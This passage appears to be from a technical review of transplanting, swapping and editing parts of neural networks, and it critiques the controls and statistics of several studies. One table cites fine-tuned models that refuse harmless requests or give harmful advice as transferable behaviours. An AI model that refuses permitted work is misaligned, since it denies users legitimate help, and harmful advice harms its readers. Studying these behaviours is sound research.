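Fine-tuning may still have changed the representation of the text. By the middle of the network, attention has already passed information from the text to later tokens, and swapping the text's activations at that point is too late to undo this. In the lower layers of Apertus, these activations did carry part of the difference on the textbook summaries. Fine-tuning greatly improved the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 at judging negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Swapping in the fine-tuned activations of the statement alone at layer 12 transferred 82% of that improvement.

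### The prompt and the answer

One can also split a model's computation by token position instead of by layer. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) swapped the cache, which holds the keys and values of earlier tokens, between three chat models and versions of them fine-tuned for 12 behaviours. One model processes the prompt, and the other uses the resulting cache and its own weights to write the answer.

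They found examples of every arrangement in the toy cases:

| What the behaviour needs | Examples |
|---|---|
| A prompt processed by the fine-tuned model | Answering in German, refusing harmless requests |
| Fine-tuned weights while writing the answer | Extracting data as JSON, parsing sentences into a fixed structure |
| Both | Harmful advice in Qwen models, if the swap leaves out the last prompt token |
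| Either one | Step-by-step reasoning in Llama |

The last two examples are less clear than the others. In one, including the final prompt token in the swap was enough to transfer much of the harmful advice, so the interaction depends on where the prompt is separated from the answer. In the other, the Llama base model already reasoned step by step fairly often, so either half had less to add.

Much of the effect came from tokens in the system prompt and the chat template, which are the same in every training example. Like grafting at selected tokens, the swap shows when the changed weights have their effect, but not which weights are responsible. With a higher learning rate, or with full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, behaviours such as answering in German moved towards a pattern where either half is enough.

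### Random layers as a control

Any swap disturbs a network, and the disturbance alone might change its behaviour. Repeating the swap in randomly chosen layers is one way to check for this. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) did so in *Many Biases, One Circuit* for the tendency to follow hints, a bias they had tried to remove with consistency training.

One team compared the DPO checkpoints of Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B with the final checkpoints after reinforcement learning, which follow hints suggesting an answer somewhat more. In six middle layers, they replaced one checkpoint's attention patterns with the other's on the same prompt. An attention pattern determines how much each token takes from each earlier one. Everything else ran on the recipient's own weights. The team measured how much a hint raises the probability of the suggested answer. The swap closed 72% and 73% of the gap between the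 two checkpoints in the two directions for Tulu-3-8B, and 61% and 62% for OLMo-2-7B. It didn't spoil answers to questions without a hint.

The first round of random controls failed in Tulu. Gupta and colleagues had required in advance that the middle layers move more than twice as much as any control set, but two random sets moved 0.63 to 0.74. Both contained layer 17, which holds the head that does most to turn the hint into an answer. They then drew 20 new sets of six layers for each model, excluding layer 17, the middle layers, and the layers with heads that attend to the hinted option. All the new sets moved less than 0.3 in either direction.

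The second round makes general disturbance an unlikely explanation. It doesn't show that the difference acts only in the six middle layers, since the team excluded layer 17 from the controls because it had worked. They noticed layer 17's effect on the same questions they used for the later test, which makes the separation between the two locations less certain. The tests also used fewer than 60 questions per model.

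Swapping layer 17 alone moved 0.68 and 0.64 of the difference in Tulu, and swapping it together with the middle layers moved 0.88 and 0.89. The separate effects add up to about 1.4, so the interaction is roughly −0.5. This looks like two parts that can each produce the effect on their own, but it may equally be Asiaee's chain, because the attention pattern in layer 17 is an activation that already reflects what the middle layers did.

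In an earlier comparison, the team put the base model's query and output weights for six hint-following heads into the SFT version of Tulu. The modified model followed the hint on 81% to 82% of the test questions, compared with 80% before the swap. When the team copied the weights of the SFT model's first 12 layers into the base model, the base model's rate of following the hint rose from 21% to 90%. The heads carry the hint's influence, but getting the base model to follow hints in a chat depends much more on the early layers that supply the heads' input.

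## Transplants meant to add a skill

Researchers sometimes transplant a module to improve a model, then treat the improvement as evidence that the module held the missing skill. The improvement may be useful whatever caused it, but to credit it to knowledge in the module, researchers also need to show that later training didn't produce it and that a different module wouldn't have worked as well.

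Four projects have made such transplants. *Network Transplanting* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) joined parts of image classifiers trained to recognize different animals. *Neural Organ Transplantation (NOT)* (Al-Zuraiqi, 2026) trained a few layers of a language model separately and inserted them at various depths. *Beyond Learning* copied weight matrices between language models to improve their mathematics. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (Shin and Hwang, 2026) combined models trained on safety with models trained on particular languages. None of the four tested a random or untrained module in place of the donor's, so the last column of the table gives the nearest substitute for that test.

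| Project | Trained after the move | Compared with | Nearest thing to a mismatched module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yang and colleagues | A small adapter | Other ways to train the adapter | Recipients trained on other categories |
| Al-Zuraiqi | The inserted layers and their neighbours | Full fine-tuning, LoRA and others | The same layers at other depths |
| *Beyond Learning* | Nothing | The two original models | Different numbers of matrices |
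| Shin and Hwang | Nothing | Joint training and model merging | Blocks with other boundaries |

### Cat layers in a dog network

Zhang, Yang and colleagues wanted a network that could learn new categories one at a time. They took the first layers of a network that recognised cats and the upper layers of one that recognised dogs, froze both, and trained an adapter between them so that the hybrid would recognise cats. They did the same for cows, horses and sheep.

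With few labelled images, training the adapter on labels alone worked poorly, so they added a second target. In the original cat network, one can calculate how strongly the output responds to a small change in each value leaving the first layers. The adapter had to give the hybrid similar sensitivities:

loss = error on labelled images + λ·‖α·D_hybrid − D_cat‖²

Here D_hybrid and D_cat are the two lists of sensitivities, in a simplified form that ignores which units are active. α puts them on the same scale, and λ sets their weight.

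The paper's most striking claim is that this method works better with no labelled images than ordinary adapter training does with 100. That result comes from a preliminary test with an adapter inserted into a single network, whose two halves already fitted together apart from a deliberate shuffle of the channels between them. A one-layer adapter reached an error of 1.75% without labels. A three-layer adapter reached 49.9%, no better than guessing. The real transplants between networks used three-layer adapters and needed labels:

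| Labelled images | Error, labels only | Error, labels and sensitivities |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.72% | 7.09% |
| 50 | 19.07% | 11.98% |
| 20 | 36.08% | 27.96% |
| 10 | 39.31% | 38.66% |

Both columns use the same transplanted layers, so the difference between them shows the effect of the training method, not what the layers contributed. Those layers were only two convolutions and a pooling step. Lenc and Vedaldi found that the first two layers of image classifiers were almost interchangeable, even between networks trained on different kinds of photograph, so the dog network's own first layers might have worked just as well.

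Another problem is that the sensitivities depend on the cat network's upper layers, which were not transplanted. Training the adapter to match these sensitivities could bring knowledge about cats into the hybrid even if the transplanted layers contained none.

### Middle layers that work best near the front

Al-Zuraiqi's method copies three neighbouring layers from about a third of the way through a language model. It connects them directly to the model's frozen embedding at one end and its output layer at the other, then trains them on 1,000 passages of Wikipedia text. The trained layers then replace three layers of a complete model. The recommended version adds 3 to 5 epochs of recovery training, which updates the inserted layers and one layer on each side, or 28.5% of the weights in GPT-2.

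The results are in perplexity, a measure of prediction error that equals 1 when a model assigns a probability of 1 to every correct token. In the main comparison on GPT-2, the untouched model scored 697.76, the transplant 17.33, LoRA 668.40 and full fine-tuning 1,352.05. In a second comparison, with the same model and number of passages, the transplant scored 27.99, LoRA 38.51 and full fine-tuning 35.50. The transplant still has the lowest perplexity, but LoRA's is only 1.4 times as high, compared with 39 times in the main comparison.

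Extra training could explain the smaller advantage. The donor layers train for five epochs before insertion and up to five more afterwards, while the other methods train for five by default. A fairer control would keep the original layers and train the same part of the model for just as long. Running the recovery training from untrained layers would show how much of the result that training can produce by itself.

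The layers worked best when inserted before their original position. After recovery training, layers 4 to 6 of GPT-2 gave a perplexity (lower is better) of 3.50 at position 1 and 9.58 at position 10. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, layers 7 to 9 gave 1.00 at position 3 and 1.63 at position 18. A perplexity of 1.00 on unseen Wikipedia text isn't believable, since no model can predict such text with near certainty. The test passages may have overlapped with the training data, or the calculation may contain an error.

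If the order of the positions is right despite this, the layers' separate training probably explains it. They had learned to work on inputs straight from the embedding, and the front of the complete model provides the most similar inputs. Al-Zuraiqi gives this explanation too, and also suggests that late layers are too specialised for the model's original task. In BERT, however, insertion at position 1 gave a perplexity of 106.2, compared with 2.86 at position 4, where the extraction rule would have taken the layers from. The best depth therefore depends on the recipient, even with the same general procedure.

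### Three times the gap

*Beyond Learning* runs two related models on the same mathematics problems and measures the average size of the activations leaving each weight matrix. It then transplants the K matrices with the largest differences from the better model into the weaker one, with no training afterward. The study reports the share of the gap between the models that the transplant closes, calculated as for weight grafting.

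The largest reported recovery is 300%. With answers limited to 32 tokens, the recipient (Phi-3) scored 6%, the donor (Phi-3.5) 8%, and the hybrid 12%. The test had only 50 questions, so these scores represent three, four and six correct answers. The 300% is the hybrid's gain of three answers over the recipient divided by the one-answer gap between the original models.

The study also tried five values of K on these same questions and reported the best one. If five hybrids all had the donor's true accuracy of 8% and their results were independent, at least one would get six or more right 69% of the time. Real hybrids share many weights and are tested on the same questions, so their results are correlated and the true figure is probably lower. Choosing K on one set of questions and testing it on another would remove this selection bias.

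The token limit also makes it unclear what improved. Both models scored between 36% and 40% when allowed 512 tokens, so many of their failures at 32 tokens were probably unfinished answers. A transplant that made the model reach its answer sooner would raise the score without improving its mathematics.

With Gemma-2-2B and its instruction-tuned version, the transplant reached 100% recovery at 32 tokens by getting two more answers right. It moved 128 of the model's 182 matrices of this type (seven in each of 26 layers), or about 70%. Matching the donor's score by moving so many matrices is poor evidence of a small mathematical module. At 512 tokens, moving 64 matrices raised the score from 6% to 14%, compared with the donor's 30%. This gain is larger, but the study doesn't compare it with moving 64 random matrices.

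### Safety training from another language

Shin and Hwang made a safety expert by fine-tuning a base model on 2,000 English examples, and language experts by fine-tuning the same model on Korean, Bengali, Swahili or Telugu. They then built hybrids meant to combine the two skills.

For both the safety expert and the language expert, their method measures how much fine-tuning changed each layer from its base weights, as a share of that expert's total change. If one expert's share for a layer is higher by more than 0.001, the hybrid takes that expert's layer. Otherwise it averages the two layers, which is merging rather than transplanting. A second version makes this choice separately for attention and the MLP.

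The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers to harmful prompts, averaged over the four languages. Two other language models acted as judges.

| Model | Llama, Gemma judge | Llama, Qwen judge | Qwen, Gemma judge | Qwen, Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 46.0 | 32.6 | 41.4 | 22.2 |
| Language expert | 53.9 | 37.8 | 51.9 | 32.3 |
| Safety expert | 24.2 | 16.0 | 41.3 | 21.6 |
| Trained on both datasets | 38.7 | 26.0 | 42.7 | 25.8 |
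| Fixed blocks swapped | 31.5 | 21.2 | 40.0 | 21.5 |
| Layers chosen by change | 31.4 | 18.7 | 38.1 | 21.5 |
| Modules chosen by change | 31.4 | 19.3 | 39.4 | 21.8 |

On Llama, the hybrids are safer than both the base model and the language experts, so the safety expert's weights evidently contribute to safety. On Qwen, the safety expert is hardly safer than the base model in these languages, so the hybrids' improvement over the language experts may come mostly from removing some of the fine-tuning that made those experts less safe. Replacing the same layers with base-model layers would test this.

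There is only weak evidence that one Qwen hybrid is safer than its safety donor. One judge scored the hybrid as safer, at 38.1% against 41.3%, but that judge agreed with human labels only 77% of the time. The other judge scored them almost equally, at 21.5% and 21.6%.

The best evidence about location comes from a side experiment on the Llama model in Bengali, where Shin and Hwang varied the boundaries of fixed blocks. Three of these hybrids each took 12 layers from the language expert and the rest from the safety expert:

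| Language layers at the bottom | Language layers at the top | Unsafe answers, Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 20.6% |
| 8 | 4 | 23.2% |
| 10 | 2 | 28.9% |

Each row has the same number of safety layers, so the difference must come from which layers they are. This suggests that the safety expert's version of layers 7 to 10 matters more than its version of the layers near the top. The pattern is only suggestive because the comparison covers one language and includes no random selections of layers, but it is better evidence about location than the overall improvement is.

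### Tracing a fact and editing it

Editing a network raises the same question as transplanting part of it. If changing a layer changes a fact that the network outputs, was the fact stored in that layer? Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, outputs correctly.

They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For a prompt about where the Space Needle is, GPT-J normally gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the words "The Space Needle" reduced this to 0.001. They then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measured the tracing effect, which is the fraction of the lost probability that came back. If the probability returned to 0.462, the effect would be 0.5.

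Next they edited different layers with ROME, a method that changes one MLP matrix to make a model give a chosen false answer. If a fact's location determines where to edit it, edits should work best in the layers with large tracing effects.

The tracing effect had almost no relationship with editing success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13.

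These figures alone could overstate the case, because ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. On average, the choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variation. That left more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

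They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to do so. Each layer adds information to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer may override what others have added. On this view, a successful edit shows where a fact can be stored, which may not be where the network had stored it.

### Random heads that work just as well

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) constructed an example where the evidence for a location at first looks strong but then disappears. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, using questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions.

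Following an earlier method, they used probes to choose the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. They then shifted each head's output in the direction of the true answers. This made the model more truthful, while doing the same to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. The difference was significant across 16 random selections of heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Most researchers would count this as a successful random control.

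But the simple push might have suited the chosen heads especially well, since it relied on the same activations as the probes. So Wang and Veitch used pairs of true and false answers to train the best edit they could find for each set of heads. For the chosen heads, the trained edit worked about as well as fine-tuning attention output weights throughout the model. It often worked just as well for the random heads, including sets that had failed before.

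They then repeated the test on 24 randomly chosen heads, one at a time. Five were about as effective as the full fine-tuning, and none of the five had scored well with the probes. If that proportion held throughout the model, about 200 heads could each control truthfulness alone. Someone who edited only one of them would seem to have strong evidence of its importance.

The heads selected with probes had a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, which are scored by comparing the probabilities of fixed answers. These heads may therefore have some special connection to what the model represents as true, but they weren't better places to control what it writes.

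### Why location can still matter

Hase and colleagues defend tracing as a way to estimate where activations carry information about a fact. An editing experiment instead tests where changing the weights will alter the answer, so their results don't show that tracing is wrong about where activations carry the information.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that editing works better at the right kind of location. Like Hase and colleagues, they found that tracing effects on the output was a poor guide to where to edit, and that edits confined to the traced components often did no better than edits to the whole model. They then looked for the MLP layers that add a fact to the representation of its subject, before later components turn the fact into an answer. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they identified these as the layers where a probe's accuracy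 rose sharply.

Edits confined to these layers held up better when the researchers asked about the fact in another format. They also resisted relearning, which the researchers tested by retraining the model on half of the removed facts and checking whether the other half returned. The comparisons included edits to random components with the same number of weights. Many edits can change an answer, so these harder tests distinguish between locations that look equally good on the original question.

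Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, created models in which they knew in advance where the knowledge was stored. They took the profiles of 1,200 fictional people from an existing dataset and divided them into six groups. When training on one group's details, they updated only a random 5% of the eligible weights, with a different 5% for each group. Existing methods for making a model forget did well when judged by the model's answers, but they mostly missed the weights that held the details, and attacks could bring the details back. A simple method aimed at the right weights made the removal much more robust.

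Location therefore matters, at least when training has confined a fact to known weights. Ordinary training doesn't confine facts this way and may spread a fact out or store it several times. The experiment also confirms that a change in a model's answers is weak evidence that an edit reached the stored information.

### From edits to transplants

Wang and Veitch's argument applies most directly to transplants that involve further training. They trained their edits on true and false answers, so the new behaviour could come from that training, and a random head could be just a convenient place to insert it. Recovery training after inserting layers can also supply new behaviour, as can training an adapter on labels.

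The argument is weaker against a plain copy. *Beyond Learning* and Shin and Hwang fixed the donor weights before building the hybrid, so a real improvement must come from how those weights work in the recipient. Such an improvement is evidence that the module is sufficient in that recipient. It isn't evidence that the module is the skill's only location unless other modules fail, and even then they may fail only because they fit badly. The random heads, for example, first seemed useless because the edit didn't suit them.

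A module that works best at a new depth is hard to describe as a store of knowledge. Suppose an MLP layer holds a fact by responding to a certain pattern in its input. At another depth the same sentence produces a different pattern, so the layer should work less well. If it works better there, either further training has changed what it responds to, or it was contributing something less specific than a stored fact.

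A hybrid that beats its donor causes a different difficulty, because the module can't have supplied all of the hybrid's ability from a store that gave the donor less. Noise is one explanation, but a real improvement is also possible. Suppose a mathematics problem has two independent steps, choosing a method and doing the calculation, and a transplant moves only the part that calculates:

| Model | Chooses the right method | Calculates correctly | Solves the problem |
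|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| Donor | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Hybrid | 90% | 90% | 81% |

The original models score 9 points apart and the hybrid gains 45 points, so the recovery is 500%. The module holds the skill of calculation, and the recipient supplied the other skills the test requires. On a test of calculation alone, the hybrid would match the donor and the recovery would be 100%.
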